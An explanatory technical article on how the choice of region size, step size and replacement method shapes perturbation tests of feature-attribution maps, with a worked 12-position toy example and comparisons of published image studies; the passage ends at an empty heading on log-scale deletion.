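# Choosing the region size when testing explanations by perturbation

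## How a perturbation test works and where region size enters

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed. The features are pixels in an image, points in time in a heart trace, or columns in a table. Together, the scores form an attribution map, which for images is usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. There are many attribution methods. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that different methods can produce conflicting maps for the same model and input. Anyone who wants to rely on a map therefore needs a way to check it.

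The test needs to check the map's faithfulness, meaning how well the map reflects what the model relied on. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the water, and a person who expects to see the hull highlighted will wrongly mark it down. The tester can't look up the right answer either, because there is usually no record of which features drove an output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if such a record existed, nobody would need to estimate importance.

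A perturbation test checks indirectly which parts of the input the model relied on. Destroying a part it relied on should change the output, and destroying a part it ignored should not. This is one of several ways to measure faithfulness, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses are not equivalent. Another checks whether the explanation's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference input, such as a blank image. A method whose formula guarantees that sum passes automatically. Perturbing regions in order of relevance is the most popular approach, according to *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025).

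### The procedure

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the version that works with regions, extending an earlier test that flipped single black-or-white pixels. A region is a group of features that the tester alters together as one unit. The test runs as follows:

1. Divide the input into regions, for example square patches of pixels or stretches of consecutive time points.
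2. Give each region a score, usually the mean of the scores of the features inside it.
3. Rank the regions by score.
4. Replace the contents of the region at the head of the ranking and run the model on the altered input.
5. Record the output for the class the model originally predicted, leave that region altered, and go on to the next one until a preset share of the input has changed.

Region size already matters at the second step, before the tester has removed anything, because it can change the order of removal even when the map stays the same. If one pixel in a 9 by 9 patch scores 1 and the other 80 score 0, the patch has a mean of about 0.012 and ranks below a patch where every pixel scores 0.02. With regions of one pixel, that same pixel would rank first.

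The fourth step needs a replacement method, since most models cannot accept an input with missing values. Šimić and colleagues compare 23 such methods on time series. Some insert a constant, such as zero or the mean. Others add noise, smooth the values or interpolate from the neighbours. For images, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes methods ranging from simple mean replacement to inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content. Samek and colleagues used random pixel values. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the prediction score, and they averaged the results over ten repetitions to reduce the effect of chance.

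The effect of a replacement method depends on the region size. Replacing a region with its own mean changes nothing when the region is a single time point, because the mean of one value is that value. Interpolation behaves similarly on a smooth signal. It nearly restores a single missing point but removes every peak in a long stretch. With methods like these, shrinking the regions also weakens each alteration.

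### Curves, areas and the order gap

A perturbation curve plots the model's output against the amount of input altered. In most-relevant-first (MoRF) order, the tester alters the highest-scoring regions first, and the output should fall steeply at the start if the map is faithful. In least-relevant-first (LeRF) order, the tester starts with the lowest-scoring regions, and the output should stay high until much of the input has been altered.

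To turn the MoRF curve into one number, Samek and colleagues average the fall in output over all the readings. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here f is the model's output for the predicted class, x₀ is the intact input, xₖ is the input after k regions have changed, and L is the number of regions the tester changes. The published score averages this quantity over many inputs. Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the tester changes three regions one at a time. The differences from the starting output are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.7, and dividing by four gives an AOPC of 0.425.

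The formula counts readings regardless of how much of the input each one covers, so region size affects the score. Suppose the output falls from 1 to 0 as soon as the first region is perturbed, and the tester stops at half the input. Regions of 2.5% give L = 20 and an AOPC of 20/21, about 0.95. Regions of 10% give L = 5 and an AOPC of 5/6, about 0.83. The curve falls as fast as possible in both cases, yet the scores differ by about 0.12, so AOPC values from different region sizes are not directly comparable.

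The order gap is the difference between the LeRF curve and the MoRF curve, and a large gap means the map separates relevant from irrelevant features. If the LeRF outputs in the small example were 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.6, the LeRF version of AOPC would be about 0.11 and the gap about 0.31. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also calculates the gap as MoRF AOPC minus LeRF AOPC, and treats a positive value as a sign that the map has identified what the model relies on. Šimić and colleagues prefer a weighted version because they argue that early differences are the best evidence of whether the ranking is right. They multiply the difference at reading i of n by ((n − i + 1)/n)³, so with twenty readings the tenth counts for about a sixth as much as the first.

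If one region covered the whole input, the two orders would be the same, so the gap would be zero for every map.

Many image studies use the terms deletion and insertion. Deletion is the procedure above, while insertion starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the original features. The German research centre DFKI, in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics, treats inserting the most relevant features first as equivalent to deleting the least relevant first. That holds only if both use the same replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) sets deleted pixels to zero but inserts pixels into a blurred image. It uses different replacements because earlier work had found deletion and insertion curves sensitive to the evaluator's settings.

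### Why a fall in the output is ambiguous

A MoRF curve may be steep even if the map is wrong about which regions matter. A photograph with scattered grey squares resembles nothing in the model's training data, so the output may drop because the input is out-of-distribution, whatever the removed squares contained.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier reached 76.68% accuracy on intact pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the input features with a constant value, its accuracy collapsed to 0.5%. They then trained fresh models on pictures with the same damage, and those reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the features still held most of what a classifier needs, so lost information alone cannot account for the collapse. The comparison has a weak point, which the researchers acknowledge: the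 retrained model is a different model and may have learned to use features that the original ignored. It shows how much information was left in the pictures, and only indirectly what the original network was responding to. (Retraining and better imputation are the two main remedies, and both have costs of their own.)

The LeRF curve provides a check that takes less computation. Šimić and colleagues show a time series for which one replacement method drives the predicted probability from 1 to 0 after a single alteration in MoRF order. In LeRF order, the probability collapses almost as fast, after two alterations, so the output was falling regardless of which region went first. The MoRF curve alone would have made both the map and the replacement method look excellent. A map of random scores can also produce a gentle MoRF decline that looks plausible, but its LeRF curve declines in the same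 way. A map with the ranking backwards looks merely bad in MoRF order, but a negative order gap shows that the ranking is reversed.

A gap near zero can still mean either that the map is uninformative or that the replacement's effect has obscured how informative it is. Testing several maps with the same replacement helps distinguish the two. If all of them score near zero, but some show a clear gap with another replacement, the first replacement was probably the cause. A map can also work on one class of inputs and fail on another, which an average gap may not show, so Šimić and colleagues also report the share of inputs with a positive weighted gap minus the share with a negative one.

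The effects of removal order and replacement vary with the data. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, scored the reliability of one removal metric under four configurations. Mean replacement in LeRF order scored highest, at 0.75. In MoRF order, mean replacement scored 0.64, black pixels 0.61 and uniform noise 0.58. The study suggests that when large areas of an image carry similar information, removing the most relevant pixels first changes little, because the remaining pixels still support the prediction. It tested LeRF order only with mean replacement, so the figures don't show whether that order would help the other replacements as much.

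### Four quantities called "size"

Researchers use the word "size" for four different settings of these tests, and a finding about one does not apply to the others. The examples below come mostly from Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring explanations.

| Quantity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region size | Features altered together as one unit | Patches 8 pixels wide, the default for region perturbation in Quantus |
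| Step size | Features altered between two readings of the output | 1 feature, the default for pixel-flipping in Quantus |
| Total share altered | How much of the input has changed by the last reading | 50%, in the experiments of Šimić and colleagues |
| Subset size | Features in a randomly drawn subset | 224 features, the default for the correlation test in Quantus |

Region size and step size are the same when the tester records the model's output after altering each region. They can differ in pixel-flipping, where each region is a single pixel. If a tester flips the 200 highest-scoring pixels between readings, wherever they are in the image, the step size is 200 but the region size is still 1. Larger steps only reduce the number of readings, because every altered input also occurs in a run with smaller steps. Larger regions produce different inputs, with solid blocks missing instead of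 scattered pixels.

When the software fixes the number of regions, the total share of the image altered depends on region size. Samek and colleagues altered 100 regions of 0.157% each, or 15.7% of the image. Quantus also defaults to 100 regions. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 100 regions of 8 by 8 pixels cover about 13%. In a handwritten digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, one region of that size covers 8%, and only nine fit without overlapping.

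The stopping point can decide which map looks better. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a pixel-flipping experiment that included Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The Integrated Gradients map produced by far the fastest initial fall, but the fall then stagnated, so stopping the test early would make the map look better than a longer test would.

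Subset size belongs to another kind of test altogether. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a number of features |S| and draw many random subsets S of that size. For each subset they add up the map's scores and also measure how far the output moves when they replace those features with a baseline value. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

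faithfulness = corr over S of ( Σ scores in S , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

The correlation test does not rank features or produce a curve, and the features in a subset need not be neighbours. Its subset size is still easy to confuse with the step size in pixel-flipping because the same value can be used for both, as *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) did.

Some attribution methods also produce their maps by removal. They cover part of the input with a window, record the change in output, and move the window along. Blücher and colleagues describe removal as a building block of both explanation and evaluation. The window's width affects the map and is set separately from the test's region size. If the two sizes match and the replacement is the same, the method has an advantage in the test. It has already measured how much the output falls when each region is removed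 on its own, so the region it ranks highest is by construction the one whose removal causes the largest first drop. This guarantee does not extend to later steps, because regions can duplicate or reinforce one another.

### What a test costs

Each point on the curve takes one run of the model. If an input has N features and each region covers r of them, a full curve for one order of perturbing the regions takes about N/r runs, plus one for the intact input. Perturbing a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 784 runs with 8 by 8 patches and 50,176 with single pixels. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* calls going through an image one pixel at a time generally infeasible.

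Perturbing only half the input halves the number of runs. Regions of 2.5% then need 20 runs per order, or 40 for both, and regions of 10% need 5 per order, or 10 for both. Šimić and colleagues stop at half because the two orders start from opposite ends of the ranking, so together they still alter every feature once.

These figures are for one input, one map and one replacement method, and they multiply as more of each are tested. Šimić and colleagues combined 25 trained models per dataset with 12 attribution methods, 23 replacement methods, two region sizes and both orders, which by their count came to 27,600 perturbation runs for each test series. Half of the runs used regions of 2.5% and half used regions of 10%. That works out at 345,000 readings of a model's output per series, four fifths of them from the smaller regions.

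## A worked example: one explanation scored with small, medium and large regions

Small regions take more runs of the model, and the extra runs don't always give a better test. The made-up example below shows why, with numbers simple enough to work through by hand.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses neural networks designed so that the correct attribution is known, and checks perturbation scores against it. The scores agreed much less with the known attribution when a network responded erratically to new kinds of input. The model below has a mild form of the same fault.

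### The model and the map

The input has 12 positions in a row, like 12 readings from a sensor. The model looks for a pattern at positions 5 to 8 and ignores the content of the other eight. Its evidence, E, depends on how many of the four pattern positions are intact:

- E = 1 if three or four are intact
- E = 0.5 if two are intact
- E = 0 if one or none is intact

The model also reacts to the damage itself. Every place where a replaced position sits next to an intact one is a border, and each border costs 0.05:

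output = max(0, E − 0.05 × number of borders)

The ends of the row don't count as borders, so replacing position 2 alone creates two borders and replacing position 12 alone creates one. The output for the intact input is 1.

The attribution map is correct. It scores positions 5 to 8 at 1 each and the others close to 0. Positions 2, 4, 10 and 12 score lowest, in that order, and the other four low-scoring positions are tied. When scores tie, the tester takes the leftmost position first.

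### Regions of one position

In most-relevant-first (MoRF) order, the tester starts with position 5. Three pattern positions remain, so E is still 1, but the change creates two borders, which lower the output to 0.9. In least-relevant-first (LeRF) order, the tester starts with position 2, which also creates two borders and lowers the output to 0.9. The order gap is 0, even though the map is right.

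This happens because the evidence is redundant, so what remains makes up for what the tester removed. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) removed patches of connected pixels because they expected a network to cope with the loss of any single pixel. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) similarly links narrowly concentrated attributions to a limited effect from removing individual time steps.

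Over the first four removals, the MoRF outputs are 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the LeRF outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. The gap between them grows to 0.7 after three removals, then narrows to 0.65 after the fourth because the LeRF output keeps falling while the MoRF output can't fall below 0.

The LeRF decline comes entirely from border distortion, a change in the output caused by the edges of the altered regions rather than the content inside them. The pattern is still whole, so no evidence has been lost. Removing positions 2, 4, 10 and 12 creates seven borders, which together lower the output by 0.35. If the four lowest-scoring positions had been 9 to 12, there would have been one border and an output of 0.95. Whether a map's lowest scores are scattered or clustered therefore changes the gap by 0.3, even though it doesn't affect how well the map identifies the pattern here.

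### Regions of four positions

Dividing the row into positions 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12 gives three regions, the middle of which coincides with the pattern. Removing the middle region reduces the output to 0, while removing either of the others creates one border and leaves the output at 0.95. The gap is 0.95 after a single step because the middle region is large enough to overcome the redundancy and removing it creates few borders.

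That result depends on luck, because a tester doesn't normally know where the pattern starts. If the grid is shifted by two positions, the regions become 1 to 2, 3 to 6, 7 to 10 and 11 to 12, and the two full-sized regions each hold half the pattern. Removing positions 3 to 6 leaves two pattern positions and creates two borders, so the output is 0.4. In LeRF order, the two short regions at the ends are removed first, and the output after removing those four positions is 0.9. The gap has fallen to 0.5, with the same map, model and region size.

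This effect is misalignment, which occurs when the grid splits the evidence between regions. A shift of two is the worst case here. After a shift of one or three, one region still holds three of the four pattern positions. Removing that region takes the output to 0, and the gap is 0.9. Averaging over all four grid positions gives a gap of about 0.81 but takes four times as many runs as using one grid.

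### Regions of six positions

With regions of six, the row splits into positions 1 to 6 and 7 to 12. Each half contains two pattern positions and four irrelevant ones. Removing either half leaves E at 0.5 and creates one border, so the output is 0.45 in both orders and the gap is 0. A random map, or one with the ranking reversed, would also get a gap of 0 here.

Part of the problem is dilution. When a region mixes evidence with irrelevant material, the tester has to alter more of the input to remove the same amount of evidence. Šimić and colleagues suspect that dilution caused the lower scores they found with larger regions on time series. But dilution alone doesn't produce the zero here. Shifting the grid by three gives regions 1 to 3, 4 to 9 and 10 to 12, and the middle region then contains the entire pattern. With this grid, altering six positions leaves the output at 0 in MoRF order and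 0.9 in LeRF order.

Five of the six possible grid positions give a gap of 0.9, and only the even split gives 0. Dilution by itself lowers the average fall per altered position from 0.25 to about 0.17, because the output reaches 0 only after the tester has altered half the input instead of a third.

### A blurred version of the map

Suppose a second attribution method produces a blurred map that gives positions 4 to 9 a score of 1 each and leaves the order of the remaining positions unchanged. The map covers the right area but also includes an irrelevant position on each side, 4 and 9.

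With regions of one position, the test distinguishes the two maps. After three removals in MoRF order, positions 5, 6 and 7 are gone under the exact map, and the output is 0. Under the blurred map, positions 4, 5 and 6 are gone, which leaves two pattern positions and an output of 0.4.

With aligned regions of four positions, both maps get the same score. Positions 5 to 8 have the highest mean on both maps, so the tester removes the same region first. The other two regions tie on the blurred map, but removing either one gives 0.95.

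| Map | Regions | Positions altered | MoRF output | LeRF output | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Size 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Exact | Size 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exact | Size 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Exact | Size 4, aligned | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exact | Size 4, shifted by two | 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Exact | Size 6 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Blurred | Size 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
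| Blurred | Size 4, aligned | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The maps tie at size 4 because the test can't detect differences inside a region. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, accept this limitation in their test, which deletes one image patch at a time. To check how much it mattered, they went from 16 patches to 64, and the attribution methods ranked similarly. Larger regions also give fewer readings and therefore coarser curves, which *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) warns are hard to compare. It also warns that removing only one or a few pixels at a time can have adversarial effects, where a tiny change misleads the model.

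The smallest regions don't always give a blurred map the fairest score. A third map, which is wrong, ranks positions 2 and 4 highest. Removing those two positions first, in MoRF order, creates four borders and lowers the output to 0.8. The blurred map's first two removals are the adjacent positions 4 and 5, which creates only two borders and leaves the output at 0.9. The wrong map therefore looks better until the third removal. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found a comparable reversal in photographs, where masking random pixels initially lowered the score faster than masking the pixels an attribution method had picked.

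### Which effects depend on the assumptions

The loss of resolution doesn't depend on the model. The tester ranks regions by their mean scores, so two maps that rank the regions in the same order produce the same altered inputs and the same curve.

The redundancy comes from the rule that three of the four pattern positions are enough. If each position contributed 0.25 instead, removing position 5 would give 0.65 and removing position 2 would give 0.9, a gap of 0.25 from the first step. Real networks may be more sensitive to single removals than this example. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing one pixel had a measurable effect on AlexNet, an early image classifier.

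Misalignment and dilution take this form because the evidence sits in one compact stretch. Suppose the pattern positions were 2, 5, 8 and 11 instead. Removing the region from 5 to 8 would remove only two of them and give a gap of 0.55. With one-position regions, a correct map would give a gap of at least 0.65 after four removals, regardless of where its lowest scores fell. Small regions therefore suit scattered evidence, despite the extra borders.

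The border rule is the crudest assumption because it treats damage as a fixed loss. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters, gave the wrong class when a small part of the image was masked, regardless of which part. The networks seemed to base the prediction on the pattern of the mask. Blücher and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mask that pushes the prediction towards "checkerboard". If the mask resembles the class originally predicted, the damage could raise the output instead of lowering it.

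Counting borders also leaves out the shape of the masked area. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that removing random 16 by 16 patches reduced accuracy faster than masking the most salient regions first, and suggests that mask shape may contribute to the difference.

### A smoother replacement

A replacement that blends in with its surroundings would make each border subtract less. At 0.01 per border, regions of one give 0 and 0.93 after four removals, and aligned regions of four give 0 and 0.99. The advantage of the larger regions shrinks from 0.3 to 0.06.

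The other effects remain. The gap after one removal is still 0, shifting the grid by two still gives 0.5, and the two halves of the row still tie, now at 0.49.

A replacement that matches its surroundings too closely can restore the removed evidence. Suppose it perfectly reconstructs any missing position whose two neighbours are intact, and that borders don't affect the output. If a map ranks positions 5 and 7 first, both are reconstructed and the output is still 1 after two removals. Removing position 6 as well creates a run of three gaps that the replacement can't fill, and the output drops to 0. With aligned regions of four, the replacement can never restore the pattern.

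Replacing a region with its own average has a related weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over image segments and found that using each segment's mean colour was the least effective at hiding information, and became less effective as the segments got smaller. Blücher and colleagues found that simple fills were more reliable with large image segments, but inpainting was more reliable with small ones.

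The tester could also soften the mask's edges. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) studies masks that alter pixels most strongly at the centre of a segment and less towards its edge. It uses these masks to produce attribution maps, but they could also be used for testing. In the example, a soft mask over positions 5 to 8 might alter the outer two so lightly that the model responds as if they were intact. E would then be 0.5 instead of 0. Even with no border effect, the gap would be only 0.5, so the tester would need a wider region to remove the pattern completely.

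### A model trained on masked inputs

Training is another way to reduce border distortion. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. They then tested the models on images missing the patch whose removal did the most harm. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 41.94% to 53.97% on these images, but only from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact images.

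The improvement could mean that the model stopped reacting to the hole or that it got better at using the rest of the picture. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two causes, which have different consequences for region size.

If the model in the example learns to ignore borders, their effect on the output becomes 0. Regions of one and aligned regions of four then both give a gap of 1 after four removals. If the model also learns to need only two pattern positions, E is 1 with at least two intact, 0.5 with one and 0 with none. With regions of one, the MoRF outputs become 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the gap stays at 0 for two removals instead of one. With regions of four shifted by two, removing half the pattern no longer changes the output, and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0. Training that removes the distortion can therefore make the effects of redundancy and misalignment worse.

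The model being tested may already tolerate masks. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found that one had learned to ignore constant patches, which they attribute to the heavy image augmentation in its training. Vision transformers divide an image into patches called tokens. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), the tester can discard tokens instead of replacing them, without the bias that masking causes in convolutional networks. Each region must then consist of whole tokens, so it cannot be smaller than one token.

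### What determines the best size

The best region size depends on how far the evidence extends, how much of it the model can lose before its output changes, and what replaces the removed parts. If the evidence is compact, it is best to use regions large enough to remove much of it in one step, but small regions work better for scattered evidence. If the model can lose a lot of evidence, the test needs larger regions or more removals. Using many small regions works less well if the replacement leaves harsh edges, and small regions are ineffective if the replacement reconstructs small gaps.

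A region can be narrower than the evidence. With regions of two in the original example, starting at position 1, removing positions 5 and 6 gives 0.4 and removing positions 1 and 2 gives 0.95. The gap is 0.55 after two altered positions and 0.95 after four. Aligned regions of four also give a gap of 0.95 after four positions, but without the intermediate reading. Removing two positions, half the pattern, is the smallest loss that lowers E. The blurred map would still give the same MoRF curve as the exact one, so regions of one would be better for telling those two maps apart.

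The tester chooses the replacement but usually doesn't know the extent of the evidence or the model's tolerance, and both can vary between inputs. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) therefore treat perturbation scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, and as conditional on the protocol, including how the tester defines the regions.

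## Image patches, from 9 by 9 pixels to gigapixel pictures

Image researchers began with the smallest possible region, a single pixel. Bach and colleagues (2015), who introduced an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), tested heatmaps on binary images by flipping one pixel at a time. Testers don't have to choose a replacement value for a binary pixel, because it has only one other value.

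A pixel in a colour photograph has about 16.7 million possible values and makes up only 0.002% of a 224 by 224 image. When Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs, they had to decide what to replace the original content with, and how much to replace at once. They defined their method for any set of locations, from single pixels to local windows, and for any local change, including noise and blur, but they used only one window size in their experiments, 9 by 9 pixels.

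### The original patch experiment

Each patch covered 0.157% of the picture, which implies that the images were about 227 pixels wide and had room for 625 whole patches without overlap. Samek and colleagues altered the top 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 pictures from each of three collections: SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes, and ImageNet, which mostly shows objects.

They compared three families of heatmap with a random ordering of the patches. Sensitivity maps score a pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output. Deconvolution maps send the output signal back towards the pixels through the network's filters, discarding negative evidence on the way. LRP divides the output among the pixels so that their shares add up to the output.

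LRP had the largest area over the perturbation curve on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Sensitivity maps did worst, and on SUN397 they scored below the random ordering. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which had learned from MIT Places and was less reliable on pictures from another source. Bach co-authored both papers, so LRP came partly from the people who designed the test. Samek and colleagues argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, because the test's only assumption is that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance.

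The gap between the heatmaps and the random order was much smaller for scenes than for ImageNet. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, while the background matters less for recognising an object. Which 15.7% of the picture is perturbed first therefore matters less in such a scene, and changing the patch size wouldn't necessarily widen the gap.

They also compared the file sizes of the heatmaps saved as images, a check that doesn't involve patches. They reasoned that a good heatmap highlights the relevant parts and little else, so it compresses well. On ImageNet, the files averaged 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for sensitivity, the same order as in the perturbation test. This only weakly supports the ranking, since a blank heatmap would compress best.

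### Why 9 by 9?

Samek and colleagues don't explain why they chose 9 by 9 patches, and they don't report results for any other patch size. They do explain why they used random noise and how they chose the number of images, which was a compromise between representativeness and computing time.

Computing time may have influenced the choice of 9 by 9 patches. With 5,040 images, 100 patches and ten repetitions, testing one heatmap method on one collection takes about 5 million runs of the network. Two configurations reportedly took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. Altering the same share of the image one pixel at a time, and running the network after each pixel, would take 81 times as many runs, or about four months at the same speed.

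But this only explains why they would want fewer readings. They could have kept the same number of runs by replacing the 81 highest-ranked pixels between readings, wherever those pixels were. The width might be odd because Samek and colleagues define each patch as the neighbourhood around a location, and a patch with an odd width has a pixel at its centre. That would explain choosing 9 over 8 or 10, but not over 7 or 11.

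Samek and colleagues write that they use 9 by 9 patches throughout the paper. Their last experiment is on CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide, where one such patch would cover 7.9% of the picture, 50 times its share of the larger photographs. In that experiment, they followed a network through training and found that the perturbation score of its heatmaps rose along with its accuracy. They present this as first evidence that heatmaps may help to judge a network and leave a thorough study for later.

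### Inherited patches and scattered steps

The region perturbation metric in Quantus implements the test by Samek and colleagues. It keeps their count of 100 regions, but its default patches are 8 pixels wide and its default replacement is black. The documentation gives no reason for the width of 8. One practical advantage is that patches of 8 exactly fill a 224 by 224 image, a common size, while patches of 9 leave a strip 8 pixels wide along two sides.

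A researcher who accepts the defaults is therefore running a variant of the original test, and the scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Black squares produce the same altered image every time, so there is no random variation to average out, but the result depends on how the network responds to them.

In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced an attribution method and the deletion and insertion tests that many image studies now use. Neither test uses patches, so the pixels altered in one step don't have to be next to each other. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia ran the official RISE code with steps of 1% of the pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, each step alters 502 pixels, about as many as in six of the original patches, and each curve has 101 readings.

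The shape of the region the tester removes depends on the attribution map. The RISE attribution method builds its maps from random masks on a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Neighbouring pixels get similar scores, so the first 502 pixels removed are likely to form one or a few solid areas. A noisy gradient map may spread the same number of pixels all over the picture. The same test with the same step size can therefore damage the image in very different ways, depending on the map.

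Danese and colleagues compared a random map with a map made by covering one square at a time, using ResNet-50. The random map had the better deletion score, 0.152 against 0.192 (lower is better), probably because changing scattered pixels disturbs the network by itself. In the insertion test, where higher is better, the random map scored 0.352 and the other map 0.655.

Not all recent studies use 1% steps. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) tested explanations of why classifiers confuse similar birds or dogs. On 500 images, they replaced 1.8% of the pixels at a time with pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They say the blur keeps the altered images closer to natural ones and reduces adversarial effects, but they don't explain why they chose 1.8%.

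| Test | Region | Pixels altered between readings | Total share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 9 by 9 patch | 81 (0.157%) | 15.7% |
| Quantus defaults, 224-pixel image | 8 by 8 patch | 64 (0.128%) | 12.8% |
| RISE deletion, 224-pixel image | Single pixel | 502 (1%) | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues, if the image is 224 pixels wide | Single pixel | About 903 (1.8%) | 100% |

A step of 1.8% is fairly coarse for explanations meant to pick out a bird's head or foot, and it could also affect close results. On the bird images with ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues' method had a deletion score of 10.27, and the runner-up had 11.14. If these are areas under the curve in percent, as is usual for this test, reading a steadily falling curve every 1.8% can misstate the area by up to 0.9 points, slightly more than the lead of 0.87. The error should be much smaller on average over 500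 images, and it may affect both methods equally, so this is no reason to dismiss the result. Repeating the test with steps of 0.5% would show whether the lead depends on the step.

In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) ran a check of this kind on the replacement method. Their attribution method is for VMamba, a family of image classifiers that scan the picture in several directions. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, their method scored significantly higher than an existing one, MambaLRP, on both sizes of the model. When they used blurred replacements, the advantage disappeared. Their method was then no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model, within the margin they allowed, and equivalent to it on the larger one. They conclude that the advantage depends on how the tester replaces the pixels. Testers could just as easily report results for a second region size or step size.

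### When all the evidence fits inside one step

The usual settings are harder to justify for larger images. A square image 8,192 pixels wide has about 67 million pixels. One hundred patches of 9 by 9 would cover 0.012% of it, so the test could stop with almost all of the image intact. A 1% step has the opposite problem because it removes about 671,000 pixels at once, as many as in a square 819 pixels wide.

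Danese and colleagues work with images of this size and much larger ones. Their largest are scans of lymph-node tissue with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, in which a classifier detects tumours. They note that the relevant evidence in a high-resolution image may occupy less than 0.01% of the picture. A 1% step is then more than 100 times larger than the evidence. If the output has collapsed by the first reading, the tester knows that the evidence was in the top 1% of the ranking, but not whether it came first or after a lot of irrelevant material.

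Some of their artificial test images are more extreme. The smallest target is a checkerboard 16 pixels wide, and the largest image is 8,192 pixels wide. With that target in that image, a 1% step covers about 2,600 times the target's area.

Their solution, log-scale deletion, spaces the readings by ratio instead of by equal amounts. The tester takes the first reading after setting 2⁻¹⁸ of the image, or about 0.0004%, to grey, and the last when the whole image is grey. That first fraction is one pixel in an image 512 pixels wide. At a width of 8,192 pixels it is 256 pixels, the same area as the smallest checkerboard. If each reading doubled the fraction removed, there would be 19 readings, 12 of them before the tester had removed 1% of the image.

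Danese and colleagues rescale the output so that 1 is its value for the intact image and 0 its value for the fully grey one. The score is the area under this curve with the removed fraction on a logarithmic axis. With the axis scaled to a length of 1, that is:

score = (1/18) × ∫ p(2ᵘ) du, from u = −18 to u = 0

Here p is the rescaled output after the tester has removed a fraction 2ᵘ of the pixels. Lower scores are better.

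Suppose the evidence is a square 64 pixels wide in an image 8,192 pixels wide, or 0.006% of the picture. For simplicity, assume the output stays at 1 until the tester has removed the whole square, then drops to 0. One map ranks the square first. Another ranks 63 irrelevant squares of the same size above it, so the tester must remove 0.39% of the image to make the output drop. With two worse maps, the tester must remove 25% and 50%.

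| Share removed when the evidence is gone | Score with 1% steps | Log-scale score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| 0.39% | 0.005 | 0.56 |
| 25% | About 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 50% | About 0.50 | 0.94 |

With 1% steps, the first two maps tie, even though one of them ranked 63 wrong squares above the right one. The log scale separates them clearly, but it gives nearly the same score to two maps at the other end of the table that the 1% steps score very differently. About 63% of the log-scale score comes from the first 1% of the image, and only 6% comes from the second half. This weighting makes sense for a small tumour or a scratch on a circuit board. For a cluttered scene with evidence everywhere, it would give most of the weight to a tiny part of what the model uses.

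### What log-scale deletion found

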